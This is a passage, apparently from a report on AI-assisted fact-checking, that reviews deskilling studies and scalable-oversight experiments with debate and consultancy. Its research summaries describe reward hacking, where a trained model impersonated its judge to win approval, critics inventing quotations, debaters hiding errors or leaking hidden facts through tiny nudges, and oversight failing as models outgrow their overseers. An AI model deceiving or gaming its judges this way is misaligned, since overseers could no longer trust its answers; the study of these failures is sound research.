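The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancer. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software at four Polish centres in the three months before and after doctors began to use it routinely. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

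Margondai and colleagues collect several of the critics' objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become less skilled.

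A Norwegian trial looked at what happens once the tool has gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
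|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but this is only limited evidence that the software did no harm. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two, so the trial can't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. They also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over the year and a half between the two phases, which could hide a loss.

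Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The chatbot experiment fits this explanation, since accuracy fell sharply right after people used the tool but much less, if at all, after a two-week break. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, and recover when they no longer have it.

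For a newsroom, that would be better than a permanent loss but still a problem. An editor who uses an agent for most articles and checks the rest by hand would work under the same conditions as the Polish doctors, with no break to recover.

### Learning a skill with AI help

Randomised experiments with beginners give clearer results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with GPT-4 did 48% better than those without it during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody could use it.

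*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar effect in adults after only a few minutes. In its reading experiment, one group answered five comprehension questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then three more without it. The other group answered all eight alone. People who had used the AI did worse on the final three questions and gave up more easily. The paper's other experiments had the same result with fractions.

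Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers who had AI help learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

These experiments mostly measure how well people learn a skill, rather than whether they lose one they already have. The pupils failed to master the mathematics in the first place, which supports the worry about juniors but is little evidence that an editor with twenty years' experience would lose the skill of checking. Some of the tests also came immediately after the AI was taken away, so the results could reflect a brief slump in effort.

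A chess experiment suggests that the effect on beginners can last. One group of students could ask an AI for advice whenever they liked, while another received it only at moments the system selected. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the first group asked about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by week 12. They also learned less than the second group, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference persisted weeks after the training ended. The students knew they were overusing the help.

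How much people use AI seems to affect how much they learn. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy users of AI in logic puzzles learned less than comparable people, while light users did about as well as those who used none. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker players may have asked more often. The scores people achieved with AI also overstated what they could do alone, so an editor-in-chief can't judge a trainee's skill from AI-assisted work.

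Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had people play a game of intercepting moving targets while an AI suggested the best moves. The suggestions neither improved nor harmed their learning. This may be because the players still had to watch the screen and act on each suggestion themselves, whereas a pupil who copies an answer can skip the problem.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people's confidence that they could verify AI answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1% over three rounds of a survey. But the survey didn't test their ability to do it. They might have seen more AI mistakes and become more realistic about how hard checking is, without getting any worse at it.

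### Telling a loss from a missed gain

"Worse without AI" can mean several things, and Trattner proposes two measures to separate them. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is the effect of past practice on later judgements:

transfer effect = later accuracy after practice with AI − later accuracy after some other activity

Everyone takes the later test without AI, on new claims and after a delay, so that it doesn't measure memory of old answers or a temporary drop in performance. The result depends on whether the comparison group practiced without AI or didn't practice.

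Tool-Removal Cost is the immediate effect of having the tool:

removal cost = accuracy with the tool now − accuracy without it now

Both figures come from people who have had the same practice. A very good tool produces a high removal cost even if its users are as capable as ever, so despite the name, a high cost doesn't mean that anyone has lost a skill.

The following figures are invented. Three groups judge the same kind of new claims without AI, two weeks after their practice:

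| Earlier practice | Later accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Checking claims with AI | 62% |
| Checking claims without AI | 68% |
| None | 63% |

The transfer effect is 62 − 68 = −6 points compared with unaided practice, but only 62 − 63 = −1 point compared with no practice, which could easily be chance. Unaided practice improved people's accuracy by five points, while practice with AI did not improve it. The six-point gap is therefore mostly a gain that people who used AI missed, rather than a loss of skill they already had.

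If the same people scored 85% with the tool and 62% without it, an editor could expect accuracy to fall by 23 points on a day when the tool was down. The drop would still be 23 points if practice with AI had taught them as much as unaided practice and they scored 91% with the tool and 68% without it.

People who only miss a gain over two weeks can still lose skill over a longer period. Two weeks without practice may do little harm, but Bainbridge was writing about operators who go without it for years. If checking with AI preserves skill no better than not checking at all, an experienced editor who uses AI would lose her skill as fast as if she had stopped checking. To test this, researchers would have to follow working editors for much longer than two weeks.

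### The trial Trattner proposes

Trattner describes a trial that would measure both effects. After a first test without AI, researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

- Answer-first AI shows its verdict and explanation immediately.
- Evidence-first AI shows the evidence, asks for the person's own judgement, and only then gives the same verdict and explanation.
- Active practice means checking similar claims without AI.
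- The last group spends the same amount of time on something unrelated.

Next, the AI groups would judge new claims with the tool switched on or off at random, to measure how much worse they do without it. Because this step gives extra practice, some participants would skip it. One to two weeks later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. Some claims would resemble the practice ones and others would be quite different. For example, someone who had practised on the Elm Street visitor numbers might get one claim about another library's visitors and another about a drug's side effects. A study of a newsroom tool should recruit journalists and add later tests.

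A trial like this has to be large. Trattner reports results from a related study in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some used an AI that gave its answer first, some used an AI that showed evidence first and gave its answer after they had made their own judgement, and some had only the sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims. The evidence-first group did slightly worse than the answer-first group, but the difference could be due to chance, and the study was too imprecise to show that the two designs were equally good. It also had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone lost skill. The AI's answers were always correct, as they were in the experiment by Rani and colleagues.

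Deciding first is a popular remedy, and it seems to make people less likely to accept wrong advice while they are using a tool. But this study gives no sign that it helps them check alone a week later.

Other designs that make people think have had some success. Trattner notes that in the mathematics trial, a version of the tutor that guided pupils through the work avoided most of the harm. Rani and colleagues analysed participants' conversations and found that people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to recognise more fakes afterwards, although they did slightly worse during the conversation. This is only a correlation, one of many the researchers examined.

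A newsroom could also have its staff do some checks by hand, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift. In the earlier example, four checkers have 24 hours a day between them. If each did one 15-minute check a day without the agent, instead of spending five minutes on the agent's evidence, they would lose 40 minutes in total, or about 3% of their time. Nobody knows whether one check a day is enough to maintain the skill, but trying it would take little time.

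### Whether losing the skill would matter

Some people would reply that losing a skill does no harm if the tool is reliable and always available. Few people regret being unable to do long division quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving. Critics in ancient Greece worried that writing would ruin people's memories, but few people today would give up writing for a better memory. Trattner accepts the general point, and says that keeping a skill matters most when people will face similar tasks without the tool and mistakes have serious consequences.

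Checking agents are much less reliable than calculators. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent gives the wrong verdict on 100 of every 1,000 claims. A practiced editor catches half of these mistakes and leaves 50, while one who has lost the skill catches a tenth and leaves 90, so losing the skill adds 40 errors. If a better agent makes only one mistake in 1,000, losing the skill adds less than half an error on average.

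So the reply gets stronger as agents improve, but it also removes the reason for having an editor approve each verdict. Even the skilled editor would have to read 1,000 verdicts for a half chance of catching the one mistake among them. A publisher that trusts its agent this much should stop calling the approval a check, and any other publisher needs editors who can still find the mistakes.

An agent cannot settle every claim. The claims it leaves to a person tend to be hard, and that person will have had less practice on easy claims, which the agent now checks. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in factories, where automating the easy parts of a job could make the difficult parts harder.

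Somebody also has to measure the agent's error rate, and agents that share its blind spots can't be trusted to do that. A few people could do it by regularly checking a random sample of claims without looking at the agent's verdicts, then comparing the answers. This work would keep them in practice, and a trainee could learn the job alongside them, so not every editor would need to keep the skill.

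## What experiments on scalable oversight show about factual claims

An editor can measure an agent's error rate only on claims that she can settle herself. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods of checking the rest, where the machine can draw on more knowledge than she can. Several experiments have tested these methods on factual claims with human judges.

### How a debate should expose a lie

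Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea of debate in *AI safety via debate*. It is a game with simple rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to cover for the other.

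"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or compare every detail of the two places, because each system has an incentive to raise the strongest points against its opponent.

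Debate can also shrink a large question to one that a person can check. Suppose one system claims that the Elm Street library had 63,000 visits last year and its opponent says the number is false. The first system must then give a figure for each half of the year, and the opponent says which half is wrong. They keep splitting the disputed period, and after about nine rounds they disagree about a single day. The judge looks up that day's count to see which system lied. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect players, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle a far larger class of problems through debate than by checking answers directly.

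Real players aren't perfect, so the method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question. The judge also needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. If the library kept no daily counts, the two systems could contradict each other forever. A dishonest debater may also be able to hide its error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes arguments so tangled that the opponent can only guess which step is false, and so can't show the judge where to look.

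Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. Researchers assign the wrong answer about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, since one model argues for its answer and a person decides whether to accept it. However, a chatbot normally argues for the answer it considers right.

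A simpler method is to have one AI system write a critique of another's answer. Critiques helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in machine-written code in 2024, although the critics also invented problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 system, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but people who used it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges assessed answers to programming and logic problems. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

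### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. Of the 68 Americans chosen from 650 candidates, half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was about whether cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks.

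Each human judge first assessed a claim alone, then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. The debaters and consultants were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Judges could ask questions during the rounds before giving a final answer. A session took about 11 minutes.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The averages for consultancy hide how strongly a single adviser moved people:

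| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | the right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | the wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | the right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | the wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

When the consultant was wrong, only 49.3% of the judges who had been right stayed right. Among those with mainstream views, 39.5% did. When the consultant was right, it corrected three quarters of the judges who had been wrong. Because it was wrong as often as it was right, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

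Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, and their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate. Sceptics' accuracy rose under both methods. It was 4.7 points higher after debate, but that difference could be due to chance. The benefit of having an opponent is therefore clear only for the mainstream judges, who were half of the participants.

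### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger experiment with a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5 (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, October 2026). Their 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half of those in each condition began with a false belief about the topic. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so they could not learn from one session to the next.

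Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The 16-point gain is large, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who changed their answers at random would also have moved up towards 50%. The groups' final scores are only about nine points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, that gap could be chance too. The result supports debate, though less strongly than the rise from 41.3% suggests.

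Pooling the judges' answers helped more. Carro and colleagues reanalysed the debate data as group votes, giving more weight to the votes of more confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Among individual judges, answers given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers.

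The researchers also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over, by asking some participants to judge a statement related to the one they had seen debated. For instance, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the debated statement itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the margin of error on the comparison runs from about 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

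AI judges read the same debates, with mixed results:

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The larger models could probably answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could help them little and might lead them to change correct answers to wrong ones.

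When three copies of the same model judged a debate and discussed it, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, a lone judge was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

### When people know that the model is usually right

In consultancy, the machine is wrong half the time, which is much worse than any chatbot people would choose to use. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always, and picked questions so that it was right on exactly 75%. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

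In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in how much the two groups improved could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, those who had read both sides did clearly better. They also relied less on the model's answer in general.

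Each participant faced one question that GPT-3.5 had originally answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. The records show that in 20 of those cases GPT-3.5 switched to the correct answer during the chat and argued for it, so the participant had no mistake to catch. In 40 cases the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. These methods would be much less effective against a model that told a consistent false story.

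In the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so a better list might have worked.

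Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this in the second wave of participants. This is probably because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms four of them feels reassured even if the error is in the fifth. An editor who checks the date, the tally and Dana Ruiz's job title could come to trust an invented quotation in the same way.

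Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. The best two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had GPT-4's answer. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answer held good researchers back, but on average it didn't give people much of an advantage.

### Why the results differ

One reason is who holds the evidence. The debaters in the COVID-19 study had sources that the judges hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier success for debate, the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the benefit may come from the quotations rather than the argument. A judge who has never seen the council's minutes learns a lot when a debater quotes the page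 that records a 7–2 vote, but she would learn as much if a search tool showed her the page.

Elasky and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything, a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting errors. This was true of the critic in three of their five pairings of models, and the judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation fits Carro and colleagues' results, since their human judges knew little about the topics and their AI judges knew a lot.

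How good debate looks also depends on what it is compared with. It looks good beside a consultant set up to be wrong half the time, because a judge who defers to that consultant will be wrong just as often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) therefore adds tests in which the judge answers without help, and others in which the consultant chooses its own side. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a strong current model that picked its own answer.

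How often the model is right can reverse the ranking. In the COVID-19 study, judges finished right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it didn't. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, these would be the results:

| How often the model is right | Trusting it blindly | Deciding after hearing it | Deciding after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
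| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

The last column stays the same because one debater always argues for the truth. The assumption that people would react the same way has some support. Recchia and colleagues' first participants knew that their model was usually right, and their final answers were right on about 82% of the questions it had answered correctly and 38% of those it had answered wrongly. So human behaviour that looks like good judgement when a model is unreliable can look like a nuisance when the model is reliable.

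### Compared with trusting the model

Most of these experiments give a discouraging answer when the alternative is to accept what a model says:

| Study | Model that helped | People alone | People with help | A model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63.2% | 70.1% | 69.8% (GPT-4o judging debates) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 85–93% (five weaker models, no debate) |
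| Recchia and colleagues, first study | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | GPT-4 | 73% (ten people) | 73–74% | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues | A Google DeepMind checking agent | 75.1% | 91.3% (agent and people combined) | 87.7% |

On the unfamiliar science, even the confidence-weighted groups scored only 65.3%, about 20 points below models weaker than the debater. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged debates about as well as people did. It reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it a participant's background and opinions and let the debaters see them too.

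Only Jain and colleagues got a better result from people and a machine together than from the machine alone. Their agent checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, running up to 50 times on each. The researchers measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and accepted that verdict when the share was at least about 62%. Several people judged each of the remaining 280 sentences, on which the agent was right only 60.5% of the time. Using the majority's verdict for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

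The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences. Search results with selected quotations worked best, bringing the combined accuracy to 91.3%. They made people more accurate when the agent's verdict was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong. Showing people the agent's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. A pair of opposing AI arguments, much like a one-round debate, made no measurable difference.

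As people gained practice, the quotations stopped giving a measurable benefit. In a later round, unaided participants had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Showing participants the agent's full output with its confidence in that round made them less accurate on the hard sentences. Whether a newsroom could copy this arrangement depends partly on how well its agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

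The best current models are stronger than all the models in the table. A stronger model raises the score for blind trust, which leaves people less room to improve on it. It may also make honest debaters better at explaining the truth and dishonest ones better at hiding it. None of the human studies compared debaters of different strengths, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Blind trust is also risky because a model might mislead people on purpose, which is the problem AI safety researchers developed debate to address. These scores measure how often a model is right when it is trying to answer correctly, so a good record on trivia is little protection against deliberate deception. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some evidence that insincerity makes debaters less persuasive, since models persuaded judges more often when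 they defended what they already believed. In direct comparisons, however, the arguments they didn't believe got higher ratings for quality, especially for clarity. The same experiments found that whoever speaks second has an advantage, so Carro and colleagues later had both debaters write at the same time.

### Debate as a way to train models

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. A model trained against a hostile critic should learn to give answers that survive criticism, and people could then use it without running a debate each time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the judge's approval as the reward and the correct answers only to measure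 the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge approved more and more answers while fewer of them were correct, a problem known as reward hacking. With a critic, this didn't happen. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

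In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic routinely invented quotations from the answer it was criticising, and the judge often believed them. In a separate 2026 study, Wells and colleagues found that debate training made answers more accurate but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

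Both teams used mathematics, where a program can confirm the final answer. Most claims in news have no such test, and Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjects without one, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes when the overseen system is stronger than the overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The rule is

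chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),

where the gap is the opponent's lead in skill at the particular game. With a lead of 400 points, the overseer wins one time in 11. A lead in general ability, which the researchers took from a public chatbot leaderboard, may translate into a larger or smaller lead in a given game.

Of the four oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, debate had the highest success rate. More able judges did better, while more able debaters were no better at misleading them. But when the model being overseen is 400 points ahead of the trusted model in general ability, they estimate that debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tosses a coin. For finding a malicious flaw that a stronger model has hidden in a program, the estimate is 10%. Both estimates assume the best available chain of overseers, in which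 the trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

The estimates are rough. The figure for 400 points is an extrapolation, because the strongest model tested (a version of GPT-4o) was only 274 points above the weakest (a small Llama 3.2 model). Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions stayed equally hard throughout. The better judges may have known more of the answers. If so, their advantage would disappear on questions that no judge can answer alone. Human judges also don't improve with each new generation of models, so the gap between judge and debaters will widen unless a capable model helps the judge.

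## Whether scalable oversight would work in newsrooms and publishing

Researchers who test debate can choose questions that suit it, but an editor has to check whatever is in the story. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen their COVID-19 claims against six criteria, then sorted the remaining claims by hand. A claim had to be realistic, checkable against reliable sources and relevant to beliefs people already held. It also needed a believable false version, wording that didn't give the answer away, and an answer that didn't depend much on when someone asked. "The library has lost a third of its visitors since 2019" might fail the last criterion, because next year's count could make it false.

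A newspaper could drop some of the criteria, since it has no reason to study its judges' beliefs. To settle a claim by debate, it would still need four things:

- a question with two answers, so that each debater has something to defend
- evidence that both debaters can cite and the judge can open
- a judge with time to read the exchange
- a later way to find out who was right

A debate can end without the fourth, but an editor who never learns who was right can't tell how often her debates produce the wrong verdict. Here is how some editorial questions compare, leaving aside the judge's time:

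| Question | Two answers? | Evidence both sides can cite? | Later test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the vote 7–2? | Yes | The minutes | Yes |
| Has the library lost a third of its visitors? | Yes, once the editor fixes the years | The annual returns | Yes |
| Does the summary match the article? | Yes, for each sentence | The article | Yes |
| Does the cited paper support this sentence? | Usually | The paper | Yes, if a specialist reads it |
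| Did an unnamed official say this? | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Will closing the branch save $400,000 a year? | Yes | Only forecasts | After a year or more |
| Is the article fair to the council? | No | The article, but no agreed standard | No |
| Does the story belong on the front page? | No | No | No |

### Where debate and critique fit

The tally doesn't need a debate, because anyone can check it in the minutes. The visitor numbers are public too, but they need interpreting. One debater would cite the fall from 90,000 visits in 2019 to 63,000 last year. If the branch did close for four months of roof repairs, the other would point out that it had 7,875 visits a month while open, compared with 7,500 a month in 2019, so it was slightly busier than before. An editor who checked only the subtraction would have approved a misleading sentence.

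A summary of a finished article also meets the conditions, but debate seems to help less here because the judge can read the article herself. A single critique would probably be enough. One model would list each sentence in the summary that the article doesn't support and quote the passage it should match, so a reporter at Bergens Tidende could confirm a wrong tally in seconds. The critique would help less with one of the faults the newspaper's development editor sees most often, a summary that misses the main point, because reporters can disagree about what that point is.

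A database search is enough to check whether a cited scholarly paper exists. Debate is more useful for checking whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it, since one system can quote a passage in favour and the other a passage against. In the Wikipedia article about the beetle, an opponent would only have had to quote the French source to show that it described a different organism. But both systems need the full text, and many papers are behind paywalls.

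### Claims without shared evidence

Suppose a council official tells a reporter, on condition of anonymity, that nobody ever calculated the $400,000 saving. Two AI systems debating whether she said it would need the reporter's notes. Sharing them could expose the official, especially if the systems run on another company's computers. Without the notes, the systems could argue only about whether the remark is plausible, which wouldn't settle the question because invented quotations are usually plausible too.

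Breaking news is also hard to verify, in this case because little evidence exists yet. An hour after a library fire, an editor may have only two social media posts and a blurred photo. An opponent in a debate can point out how weak that evidence is, which might persuade the editor to wait, but it can't supply a fire report that nobody has written yet.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports this limit in a field with far better records. It describes a tool that shows food scientists the evidence behind a chatbot's answer. The evidence comes from a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, extracted from more than 155,000 papers. Six people with food-science experience used the tool to trace doubtful answers to their sources. They couldn't check a fact that was missing from the retrieved evidence unless they already knew it.

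### What the debates would cost

Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged about 11 minutes across debates and consultancies. Suppose a newspaper publishes 200 articles a day, about as many as VG, and each contains ten checkable claims.

| | Every claim | 2% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims debated per day | 2,000 | 40 |
| Judges' time | 367 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Judges needed at six hours each | 61 | 1.2 |
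| Cost at $40 an hour | about $14,700 | about $290 |

The four checkers in the earlier example could judge debates on 40 claims in less than a third of their day. The work would probably take longer in practice, because a newsroom's systems would have to find the relevant sources, which Rahman and colleagues supplied to the debaters, and the judge might want to open the documents instead of relying on quotations. Carro and colleagues found a benefit from pooling votes. If three people judged each claim to get some of that benefit, the work would take the four checkers 22 hours between them and leave almost no time for anything else.

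### Why the result depends on which claims go to debate

If the newspaper debates 2% of its 2,000 claims, it prints the other 1,960 without a debate. At the error rates in the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, about 14 of the 200 articles would contain a false claim. The next table assumes that each of those 14 articles contains one false claim and that judges are right 70% of the time about both true and false claims, which is roughly the accuracy people reached after the COVID-19 debates.

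| How the desk picks its 40 claims | False claims debated | False claims caught | Sound claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12 |
| With a screen that finds half the false ones | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| With a perfect screen | 14 | 10 | 8 |

If the desk picked claims at random, it would catch about one false claim every five days. With a screen that finds half of the false claims, it would catch five a day. If better debaters then made the judges right 90% of the time, the desk would catch only one or two more a day, because the other seven false claims would never reach a judge. Doubling the share that the screen finds would let the desk catch five more.

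More accurate judges would also reject fewer sound claims, which would matter to a newspaper that cut every rejected sentence, and to its reporters. With the middle screen and judges who are right 70% of the time, two thirds of the rejected claims are sound, because most claims in the debates are sound. If the judges are right 90% of the time, the number of sound claims rejected falls from ten to about three.

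The newspaper could use a checking agent to screen claims and debate only the ones the agent flags as uncertain. Jain and colleagues' agent flagged about 15% of its sentences. At that rate the newspaper would have to debate about 290 claims a day, which would take 53 hours. If it debated only 2% of its claims, it would leave out most of the doubtful ones. A bigger problem is that the agent can be confident and wrong. Its accuracy figures imply that Jain and colleagues' agent made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it never flagged. Even perfect debates about the flagged sentences would have left more than half of its mistakes in place.

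An editor can also choose which claims to check by how much harm an error would do, as Full Fact's experience with trivial fakes suggests. She would catch fewer errors, but they would be more serious. After publication, readers' complaints help her choose. If Dana Ruiz writes in to deny a quotation, the editor knows which sentence to examine and already has two opposing accounts of it. Debate might therefore suit a corrections desk better than the production of a daily paper, although complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices.

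### True statements that mislead

A judge can reach the right verdict and still be misled. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe is right and can prove this in several ways. By choosing the evidence that points to neglected maintenance, the debater can also suggest who is to blame, which nobody asked about. The opponent gains nothing by correcting that impression, because the debate is decided only on whether the bridge is safe.

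In the library example, a debater could likewise cite the repairs, a cut in opening hours or the growth of e-books to show that visits fell. All three could be true and support the verdict, but the first two would leave an editor thinking that the council drove readers away, while the third would suggest that readers lost interest.

Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical version of debate. One system works through a long calculation and reports a probability at each step. Its opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then tests only that one. Because the judge's test relies on random samples, it has to tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this by nudging every report slightly up or slightly down, depending on some fact that isn't part of the question. No single nudge is large enough to lose the debate, but together they reveal the fact to anyone who has the whole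 record. The amount of information grows at least in proportion to

(size of the nudge)² × number of steps,

until the record has given the fact away completely. A debater that makes its nudges half as large therefore needs about four times as many steps to convey as much.

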